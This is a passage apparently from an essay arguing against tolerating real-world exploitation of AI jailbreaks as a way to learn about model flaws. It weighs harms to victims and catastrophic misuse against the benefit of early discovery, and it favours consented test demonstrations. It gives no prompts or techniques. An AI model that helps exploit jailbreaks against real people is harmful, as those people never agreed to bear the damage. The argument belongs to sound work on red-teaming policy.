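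Neither the customers whose accounts the group used nor the women in the images had agreed to be harmed so that Microsoft could learn about flaws in its system. Compensation might make up for a stolen balance, but it would not undo the images. A developer can learn about such flaws by paying for a demonstration that uses test accounts and images of people who have consented.

When misuse could be catastrophic, even a tiny chance of harm can outweigh the benefit of finding a flaw earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 people who used a jailbreak would cause $10 billion in damage. Each additional user would then add $100,000 of expected harm. A developer cannot cap such damage by limiting an agent's budget, and nobody could reverse it.

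Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who argue for more openness, would keep the full prompts secret. Tolerating exploitation goes further than publishing the prompts, because it gives people permission to use them. Tolerance would also teach the developer very little that a safe demonstration could not. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge, for example, proved that the flaws were real without having to make a chemical weapon.
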